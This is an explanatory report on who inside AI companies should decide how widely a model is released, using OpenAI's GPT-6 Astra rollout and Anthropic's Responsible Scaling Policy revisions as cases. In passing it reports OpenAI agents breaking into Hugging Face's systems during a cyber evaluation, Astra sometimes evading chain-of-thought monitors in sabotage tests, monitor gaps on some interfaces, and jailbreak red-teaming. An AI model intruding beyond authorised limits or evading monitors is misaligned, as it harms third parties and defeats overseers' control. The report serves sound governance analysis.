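# Who Should Decide How Widely an AI System Is Released: Authority Inside the Companies That Build It

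## What a decision about deployment scope involves

The deployment scope of an AI system is who its developer makes it available to, with which capabilities and tools, and under which safeguards. This report mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A small number of companies build the most capable models. Rules in California and the European Union require the largest developers to document how they manage severe risks, but the company still decides whether to release a model.

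Deciding how widely to release an AI system involves more than approving or rejecting its release, and several groups could make the decision. Executives run the business and usually decide. Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, and directors oversee both groups. Other candidates are trustees with no financial stake, licensed professionals with a right to refuse, and outside evaluators.

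### The dimensions of scope

A developer can offer a model to its own staff only (internal deployment), to a few chosen organizations, to paying subscribers, or to anyone with a browser. It can also exclude people by country, by age, or for suspicious account activity. In a staged release, the developer moves through successively larger groups, with a decision before each step.

Developers can choose a model's capabilities and tools separately from who gets to use it. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or operate a computer and run code for hours with nobody watching. Developers can also train a model to refuse certain tasks for most people but do them for some.

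Safeguards are checks on how the model is used. Some are refusals trained into the model. Others operate outside it: classifiers (smaller programs that read the traffic and block dangerous content), identity checks and account suspensions. All of them also stop some harmless work, and the decision about scope includes how much of that to tolerate.

The last dimension is whether the developer can reverse a release. When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its servers, so it can tighten the model's refusals, close an account or withdraw the model. When it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a copy can run it, train it further to remove the refusals and pass it on, and the company cannot recall the copies. Meta long favoured open release, but Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would be "careful about what we choose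 to open source", according to a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Even with a hosted model, closing a user's account does not take back a working method of attack the user has already obtained.

The idea that release is a matter of degree predates the current models. Toby Shevlane argued in *Structured Access* (2022) for controlled access as an alternative to handing over a model. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) set out a scale from fully closed to fully open.

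### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework, which bears on these decisions, is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what must be in place before it proceeds. When the Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 versions, it found frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

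OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, that duty starts during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

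OpenAI wrote a companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. It covers, among other things, the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

- Staff work out scenarios in which a model could cause that sort of harm.
- They run tests with scores fixed in advance, where a high score indicates that the model may have reached the next tier of risk. They treat the result as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may later draw more out of the model.
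- They weigh other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse it.
- They estimate the risk that remains once the safeguards are on. If it is too high, the company adds safeguards or does not deploy.
- They write down why the remaining risk is acceptable, and under what conditions that reasoning would stop holding.

This procedure leaves much undecided, including the order in which customers get a model and the time between steps. OpenAI describes even the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

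A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the tests, their results, the safeguards and the known weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes a longer internal report on safeguards against severe harm and omits details useful to attackers. Outsiders therefore had a shorter account of those safeguards than the people who decided on the release, and they got it after the decision, because OpenAI published the card on release day. Six days later, OpenAI added a fairly important caution that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests (tests of whether the model stays within what people authorize) does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

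### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level in cybersecurity. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while running a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. OpenAI says it rolled Astra out internally weeks before the public launch.

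On September 1 the company announced the Critical designation and said in the same post that it considered the safeguards sufficient for release. The rollout began two days later. Releasing Astra involved at least ten choices.

| Choice | What OpenAI settled on |
|---|---|
| Which danger levels does the model reach? | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, below High in AI self-improvement |
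| Who gets it first? | A limited set of organizations |
| Who follows? | ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, then developers through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, all "over the coming days" |
| What is the default inside a large customer? | Off, until the customer's administrator turns it on |
| What cyber work may ordinary users do? | Reviewing code for flaws and patching them, but not writing exploits |
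| Who may do advanced cyber work? | A small group of "alpha testers", with vetted defenders to follow |
| Who may do sensitive biological work? | Vetted life-science organizations, through a separate program |
| Who gets less than the standard version? | Accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, and users it believes are under 18 |
| What watches the model in use? | A monitor that reads its reasoning and actions and can halt a task |
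| When do the cyber limits loosen? | "In the coming weeks", with no fixed date |

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the order in which customers got access and the default settings. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the first organizations to get access belonged to a program called Daybreak. Price is also part of deployment scope, because it limits who can use a model heavily.

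Even the top row took judgement, because the evidence was mixed and OpenAI chose the more worrying reading. Supervised by OpenAI specialists, Astra attacked a well-protected browser. It succeeded after 29 hours against a build that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, set Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, against 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges rated "Elite".

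The rows on cyber work show how much one model's behavior can differ between groups of users. OpenAI gives vetted defenders a more permissive setting called Daybreak Blue. In the company's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (a program that shows a flaw can be attacked). With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For authorized mock attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The permissive setting still has limits. On a separate set of advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, but the results mean that approving Astra for a bank's security team is close to approving a different product from the one ChatGPT subscribers would get.

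Stricter settings can block legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its launch safeguards would sometimes interrupt such work, including work by defenders, and expected them to create more friction than it ultimately intends. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, measured the same trade-off in biology. It found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but a vaccine researcher whose harmless requests were refused might not.

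OpenAI also released Astra with a weakness it had measured. One of the main safeguards is a monitor that reads Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. OpenAI found this reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers instructed Astra to evade the internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said it took the decline seriously, but it weighed this against Astra's better record of staying within its authorized limits and released the model. That decision may well have been reasonable, but someone had to decide to accept the risk, because test scores alone could not settle whether it was acceptable.

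What the monitor can do depends on how a customer reaches the model. The monitor does not run on one of OpenAI's older developer interfaces, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On some requests through the newer interface, it can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. The ability to intervene, which is much of what makes hosted access safer than published weights, is therefore stronger for some users than for others.

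The scope kept changing after launch. On September 29 OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents expose people to different risks than a chat window does, even though the model is the same. A right to block the September 3 launch would be of little use if it didn't also cover later changes like this one.

### Who takes part, and with what power

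Five groups usually take part in a release decision: product and research leads, safety staff, executives, directors, and outside testers. Each person's authority is better described by whether they can propose, advise, decide, veto or audit than by their job title.

Product and research leads typically propose a model, a release date and a list of customers. Everyone else reacts to that plan, which gives the leads more influence than their formal position suggests.

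Safety staff advise on the decision, but the person who makes it can overrule them. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the risk assessment and the safeguards and makes a recommendation. For Astra, the group made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

Whoever decides how widely to release a system can choose any option, including ones nobody proposed. Executives generally hold this power. A veto is narrower because its holder can stop a release that others want but cannot order one or pick the customers, and can affect the safeguards only by refusing until someone else changes them. Directors may hold a veto, as OpenAI's board safety committee does on paper.

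An auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules and whether the evidence supports its claims. Auditors cannot stop a release directly, so the audit's effect depends largely on who receives the findings. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give someone this assurance role, alongside roles for owning, monitoring and overseeing risk. Among the 2025 frameworks that the Future of Life Institute compared, Meta's and xAI's mentioned no audit function, and the independent audits in OpenAI's covered security controls rather than release decisions.

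Outside testers can provide useful evidence about a model without auditing the company's decision about its release. For Astra, four private firms looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI let them see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, which ordinary customers cannot see, and they found no jailbreak that met the criteria for severity. The firms did not check how OpenAI weighed this evidence, and they had no vote. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI "may" seek input of this kind, so in general the company also chooses whether to ask.

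One person can hold several of these powers, and hold them over some choices but not others. A safety team might be able to block a model's launch but have no say over when the company loosens the model's cyber limits. Most of the frameworks use the word "oversight", which can mean a veto, an audit, or only that someone is informed.

### What to want from whoever decides

Whoever decides how widely to release a model should know enough to judge the risk, and much of that knowledge is available only inside the developer. For example, OpenAI's internal testers could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguard policies while attacking the model, and no outside interface shows either. The decider also has to understand the people who might misuse the model and the defenders who would go without it if access were too narrow.

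The person who decides should also have no interests that conflict with sound judgement. This is hard to arrange when the company sells the dangerous capability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees selling cyber defence as an essential source of income, and that it ranks among the top priorities of the executive who recently took charge of revenue. An executive who decides which customers may use Astra's strongest cyber features therefore also decides how widely that business can sell.

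Accountability to the people affected is the hardest of the three to find. OpenAI's own catastrophic scenarios for Astra include disruption of critical infrastructure and a major intrusion into international financial systems, and many of the people these would harm are not its customers. Customers can complain when a release is too slow. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered rollout frustrated users, and that chief executive Sam Altman apologized and promised broader access soon. People at risk from a release that is too wide have no obvious way to object, and often won't know they have reason to.

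No candidate has all three in full. Executives have the widest view of the company and the strongest stake in its sales. Safety staff know the model best, but they work for the executives. Directors and trustees can be less tied to revenue, but they depend on the company for most of what they know. A licensed professional would owe a duty to the public but be paid by the developer, and an outside evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show. None of them answers directly to the person whose bank or power supply fails.

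## The case for leaving the decision to company executives

When OpenAI released Astra, safety staff made recommendations and executives decided. Anthropic has worked in much the same way, and many companies handle other risks like this. There is a good case for this arrangement, though its strength depends partly on what the written rules require of the executive and who can change them.

### The decision rule at OpenAI

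Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write two reports for the Safety Advisory Group. The Capabilities Report gives the test results. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, matches each to a safeguard, and estimates the risk that remains. The group can then recommend the release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI expects the group to keep such proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

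The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can decide without the group, so the group cannot hold up a release by withholding its advice, which OpenAI calls a "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

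The group itself approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and decides doubtful cases about whether the framework applies to a model. These powers are useful because a model outside the framework never reaches the formal review. But they come early in the process, and neither lets the group stop a release that leadership wants.

OpenAI has committed to having sufficient safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. The chief executive makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the commitment limits the chief executive only if they judge honestly or the board steps in.

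Executives also control who assesses risk. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That page is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence of how much the work itself changed. The decision rule did not protect the team, since under the framework leadership provides the resources for this work.

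OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it goes to outside users. The post adds that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. That is looser than the framework, under which the SAG reviews every covered deployment. The blog post may simply be less exact than the policy, but anyone relying on the SAG's review would want to know which wording is right.

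### The rule at Anthropic, and the two compared

Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the final decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who was responsible for carrying out the policy. Company officers still made the decision, but both had to agree, so an RSO who disagreed had more power than an adviser would have.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it three more times by the end of May. In its public notes on those versions, Anthropic (2026) announces no change to who makes the final decision. It does describe new powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April, the Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. These powers apply to the evidence about risk, and Anthropic does not describe them as powers over a release.

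| Policy | Who prepares the assessment | Who decides | Who can overrule | Is internal deployment covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Staff write two reports; the SAG reviews them and advises | The chief executive or a delegate | The board | Yes, for major new agents, with extra duties for the most dangerous models |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Staff, with recommendations from the SAG | No named person; OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework | No named body; the board of OpenAI Ireland has oversight in the EU | "In some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
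| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2024, rewritten 2026) | Anthropic, since 2026 in a Risk Report every three to six months | The chief executive and the RSO in 2024; no change announced since | No power of reversal announced; the Trust can request outside review | Yes in the 2025 version; the August 2026 Risk Report describes a review before internal use |

The last column matters because a model can do damage before any customer has it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against a model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use if the model is rated High in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set deployment standards for the company's employees as well as its customers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the review that comes before internal deployment and how the company treats unreleased models.

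### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company used the Preparedness Framework in September to rate Astra as Critical. The newer framework therefore supplements the older one and does not replace it.

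The newer document gives much less detail about who decides, though. It says a model "may be approved" once the remaining risk is acceptable, but doesn't name who approves it. The Preparedness Framework lists the SAG's duties, while the newer framework mostly mentions the group as a source of recommendations, alongside outside experts, and as one of seven parties that may propose changes to the document. For the rest, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

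The Preparedness Framework and OpenAI's newer framework describe the top level of cyber capability in almost identical words. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but the newer framework does not.

In other ways the newer framework is more demanding. The older one concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The newer one covers much smaller incidents, so someone worried about medium-sized disasters might well prefer it. It also covers manipulation of public opinion and loss of human control over a model, and it requires OpenAI to decide at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models.

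The missing decision rule still matters because California's law requires large developers to follow the framework they publish to comply with it, and OpenAI's is the newer framework. A regulator checking whether OpenAI had complied would probably start with that document, which doesn't specify who decides and includes no duty to halt. OpenAI could hardly disown the appendix that the framework refers to, but a cross-reference is harder to enforce than a plain commitment.

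On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the older framework, most of which dates to December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the framework to Astra anyway, linking to the April 2025 version in its announcement.

### Why an executive might be the right person

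If a release goes badly, it helps to know who approved it. When a committee decides, each member can blame the others. Under OpenAI's rule, one person accepts the risk and cannot claim that the safety staff made the decision. This only helps if someone can hold the executive to account afterwards, which at OpenAI mainly means the board. Still, the board, a court or a journalist would know whom to question first.

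An executive can also act on more of the problem than a safety reviewer can. A reviewer who finds a weakness can ask for a safeguard, which the executive can fund. Both know the model's test results, but the executive also knows what engineers could build in a month, which customers have asked for access and why, and what else needs the same staff and computers.

In response to the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI introduced monitoring that samples every token (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin put the extra computing at roughly 20%. OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A safety team could hardly have imposed that much extra computing on the rest of the company by itself.

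The same episode also counts against the argument. OpenAI was not running that monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Its leaders made this mistake despite having better access to the model than anyone outside. Such access helps less if none of the people deciding has a reason to argue for the more pessimistic interpretation.

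The strongest argument for executives may be that a release has benefits, and someone has to take them into account. The SAG's job is to judge whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. People will blame a reviewer with that job if a release goes wrong, but hardly ever if a useful release comes late. Such a reviewer, given the final say, would probably be too cautious about Astra's stronger cyber features, which help defenders find flaws before attackers do. The executive has to answer both to people harmed by a release and to people who lose out when one is delayed. But the executive also considers revenue, which the public has no reason to weigh as heavily.

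### Rules that turn out badly

Companies write their safety rules before they know what the next model will be like, so some of the rules will be wrong. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late and said that the delay allowed better tests. Holding rigidly to the deadline would have produced worse evidence, and a three-day delay is hard to object to. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, but this also meant that the company relaxed a rule it had failed to meet.

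The same review listed other lapses, including some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Tests in one area weren't designed to show the safety margin the policy called for, and Anthropic wrote that its current methods couldn't give a confident figure for that margin. The company judged that every lapse posed minimal risk. It may have been right, but it was assessing the consequences of its own failure to follow a policy it had written.

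OpenAI faced a larger version of this problem with Astra. Its April 2025 framework gave example safeguards for models rated High but set no standard for Critical, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached it while OpenAI was still working on the update, and OpenAI set out the safeguards it required for critical capabilities in the post that announced the rating. Someone had to decide what "sufficient" meant for a kind of model nobody had written rules for, and a company can't make a legislature decide. But OpenAI's leadership therefore both set the standard for the company's most dangerous release so far and judged that Astra met it.

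The framework also includes one exception. If another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

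The reasoning is that once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, strict limits on OpenAI's version prevent less harm. The conditions are sensible, and the public announcement in particular gives outsiders something to check. But the executives who would benefit from looser limits also judge whether the overall risk has gone up. If several developers each stay slightly stricter than the worst one, the industry can end up with much weaker safeguards than any of them first promised.

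### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, is the clearest case of a company choosing discretion over a fixed rule. Earlier versions required Anthropic to put a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, in place if a model crossed a stated threshold, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In the 2025 version, Anthropic summed up the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept the risk below acceptable levels.

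Version 3.0 splits Anthropic's old promises into two sets. The first contains the protections Anthropic plans to pursue whatever other companies do. The second is more ambitious, and Anthropic thinks it would manage the risk adequately if the whole industry adopted it. The company no longer promises to meet the second set on its own.

Two kinds of publication partly replace the fixed thresholds. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Risk Reports explain how the models' abilities, possible threats and protections fit together, and assess the overall risk. In some circumstances outside experts must review a report and publish their view of it, but Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require this.

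*Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026), the post that explains the change, gives three reasons for it. The thresholds had turned out to be vague. Anthropic's models by then passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

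The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models crossed the thresholds, but governments moved slowly and focused more on competitiveness and growth.

The third was that a single company might be unable to provide the higher levels of protection. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights from theft, in which the research organization RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but said it rejected this because it would defeat the purpose of the policy.

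The third of these reasons is the strongest. If nobody can build the required protection alone, keeping the old promise would mean stopping. Vague thresholds weakened Anthropic's case for asking other companies and governments to act, but they did not stop the old rule from working inside the company. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it, and by its own account it did take this precautionary approach.

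A defender of the change would say that stopping alone could leave the world no safer. Less careful developers would carry on, and the company that stopped would lose its influence over them and its ability to study the most capable models. This argument is serious, and executives at any company that thinks itself more careful than its rivals could make it. It is hard to test because nearly every developer could sincerely believe that about itself.

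### Can a company bind itself?

The obvious objection is that a commitment doesn't bind a company that can revise it. A promise matters most when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic revised its promise before reaching the higher levels, where keeping it would have been hardest. The company presented the timing as openness, because it said in advance that it might not be able to meet the requirements alone. That is better than quietly breaking the promise, but people who trusted the company because of the promise still lost that reason to trust it.

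Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed version 3.0 among Anthropic's actions that he thought fit badly with its stated concern for safety. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also criticized Anthropic for being the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its main policy, one that had no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI has a similar pair of frameworks, though its newer one covers internal deployment in a limited way.

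Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin at length with a list of his own, which included the company's support for California's safety law, its strict filtering of biological content and its delay of the Mythos model. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes extensively about AI and often criticizes Anthropic, accepted that the company had given up a good deal by making these choices. He also thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the company to make them. He calls its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate.

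Amodei's list is evidence about the people in charge, whose record matters a lot if executives are to decide. It is weaker as a reply to the objection about the rule, because the next chief executive will have the same discretion but not the same record, and a company's situation can change faster than its leadership. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even where the policy does not require it. The critics, who had not doubted this, wanted a case in which Anthropic would have to pause.

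A better reply is that public goals can put pressure on a company without binding it, and there is now a little evidence for this. One goal on the Roadmap was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, focused on chemical and biological weapons, that did at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The company had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by the target date of January 1, 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run from April to September.

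That is an achievement if the comparison holds up, though Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. It was also a research project the company had good reason to want, and reaching the goal didn't require holding back a product. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a goal conflicted with a launch date.

Anthropic's earlier experience, however, supports hard conditions on release. The company says its old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous content, because it needed them to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. It put ASL-3 protections into use in May 2025 and later described the costs as reasonable. This suggests that a company should keep hard conditions where it can meet them and use softer goals only for protections it cannot yet build.

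Even hard conditions need some limit on who can remove them. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, as it does for releases. Material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see that a rule has changed and argue about it. But the executives whom the Preparedness Framework is supposed to restrain can rewrite it without anyone else's consent, unless the board reverses them.

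## The case for giving internal safety reviewers a veto

When executives can overrule the safety staff and rewrite the rules, the safety staff have only as much influence as the executives allow. One remedy is a veto that would let safety reviewers stop a step they judge too dangerous, whether a public release, a move to internal use or the restart of a test. Executives would still make the other decisions, including what to build and which customers to serve first.

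An executive has to weigh safety against revenue, staff time and what rivals are doing, and a long series of reasonable-looking compromises can add up to a bad one. A reviewer has a narrower job and so has less reason to make each compromise, even if reviewers are no wiser than executives. A veto also matters before the decision, because a product lead who needs a reviewer's approval rather than just an opinion will probably bring the evidence early instead of the day before launch.

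If a company rejects its advisers' view, they can do little except resign. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the example of Axon, the company that makes Tasers, which announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Schuett and his colleagues suggest that an ethics board at an AI company might be able to veto a deployment, or at least delay it, depending on the powers the company gives it.

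### The three lines model

Large companies that face serious risks often divide the work of managing them into three lines. The first line is the people who run an activity and are responsible for its risks. The second line sets standards for them, checks their work and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board. In a bank, a lending team makes loans, a risk department sets limits on them, and auditors check whether both did their jobs.

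At an AI developer, the first line would include the researchers who train models, the engineers who build safeguards and the product leads who plan releases. Safety reviewers would form the second line. Internal auditors would check, among other things, whether the reviewers had seen all the evidence.

Job titles don't reliably show who manages risks and who reviews how others manage them. An engineer who builds a classifier to block dangerous requests works on safety, but someone else should judge whether the classifier is good enough. A team that tests models for dangerous abilities also does work that carries its own risks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) mostly does review, or second-line, work. But OpenAI describes it as a cross-functional group of company leaders, so some members could end up reviewing their own departments' work.

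The veto should belong to the safety reviewers in the second line, not to the auditors. Auditors who could block a release would later have to audit their own decision. They are more useful if they stay out of release decisions and check whether the reviewers' veto works in practice.

### What internal auditors would check

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe what the third line could look like. They credit Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the ethics-board paper, as among the first to argue that internal audit could cover organizational risks that model tests miss.

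Gomez and colleagues describe three levels of audit. At the model level, auditors ask whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model behaves, and whether classifiers still work under attack. At the system level, they look at what surrounds the model, such as who can access unreleased models, whether monitoring produces useful alerts and whether staff can contain a problem in time. At the governance level, they examine who can approve a release, when staff must escalate a concern and how anyone overrides a safety control.

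Governance audits cost the least and hardly slow releases, and their findings stay current because lines of authority change slowly. But good paperwork can mislead auditors. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but still left known security flaws unpatched. Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date as people find new jailbreaks.

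To test a veto, auditors could take a sample of past approvals and ask whether the reviewer had the full results, had time to read them and could realistically have refused. They would also have to check that the safeguards the reviewer relied on were running.

Gomez and colleagues compare staffing audits with an in-house team, an outside firm or a mixture of the two. In-house auditors know the company and can see sensitive material without taking it outside, but people may feel that the company is checking its own work. If the auditors come from the safety teams, they may have to audit controls they recently helped design. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and may want to sell it other services.

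Schuett and colleagues favour an internal audit function that combines company staff with outside specialists. A chief audit executive employed by the company runs it and brings in specialists where needed, and the company can still limit the most sensitive material to its own auditors. The function reports directly to the board, which also approves the audit plan. This would help directors, who they note often work part-time and rely on management for information.

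But audits are slow. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues put major model releases at roughly one every 110 days. Even the rapid reviews they describe take six to eight weeks. An auditor can tell the board that the release process is failing but will rarely be in time to stop a particular release, so someone closer to the work must be able to stop it.

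### How to build a veto

A right to refuse is worth little if the company can go ahead whenever the reviewer says nothing. OpenAI's leadership can currently decide without the company's Safety Advisory Group. Under a stronger design, no step proceeds until a reviewer accepts a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The team that wants to take the step has to write the safety case.

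Suppose a team wants to test how well a model can attack software. In its safety case, the team might claim that the agents under test cannot reach the internet. It would list the ways an agent might get online, the control that blocks each one, the evidence that the control works, and what observation would prove the claim wrong. If someone saw an agent on the internet, the approval would lapse and the test would stop until the team had a better case. The reviewer wouldn't have to prove that the test was dangerous, which is often impossible with a new model.

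Developers of weaker models could often argue simply that the models weren't capable of serious harm. That argument fails once a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so any safety case for releasing it had to depend on the safeguards, and someone had to judge how well they would work.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this design. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The warning is fair, since a reviewer could accept a well-written case that rests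 on a false assumption. Requiring developers to write the document is also a weaker safeguard than making them wait until someone independent accepts it.

If product leads set a reviewer's pay or decide on promotions, the reviewer has a reason to approve releases. Reporting to the board removes much of that pressure, provided the board also controls the reviewer's hiring, pay and removal. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to have similar protection, including pay that doesn't depend on how development or deployment goes. Reviewers can't be as distant from the research as auditors, because they must work daily with the people building the model, but the company can at least avoid paying reviewers a bonus for a launch.

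Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, so the company needs a way to override them. It could let the chief executive override a refusal after sending written reasons to the board. In practice, this would give reviewers something closer to a power to delay than a veto, although it would make a quiet override much harder. Or the company could let only the board override a refusal, so executives would have to persuade directors who had also heard from the reviewer. Either way, whoever overrides should state which part of the reviewer's argument they reject, so that auditors can later check that reasoning against what happened.

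### What "may be reviewed" leaves open

The first of the two safety reviews in OpenAI's November 2026 post takes place before internal deployment, which carries risks of its own. Once a model is deployed internally, OpenAI's employees can give it access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post.

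According to the post, determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, but an outsider can't tell from this who chooses which ones the group reviews. If the team that wants to advance the model chooses, it can keep the hardest cases from the SAG. An outsider also can't tell whether the model can advance while the group is considering it, or whether anyone records the reason when the group isn't consulted. Even a compulsory review would not be a veto, because the SAG only makes recommendations.

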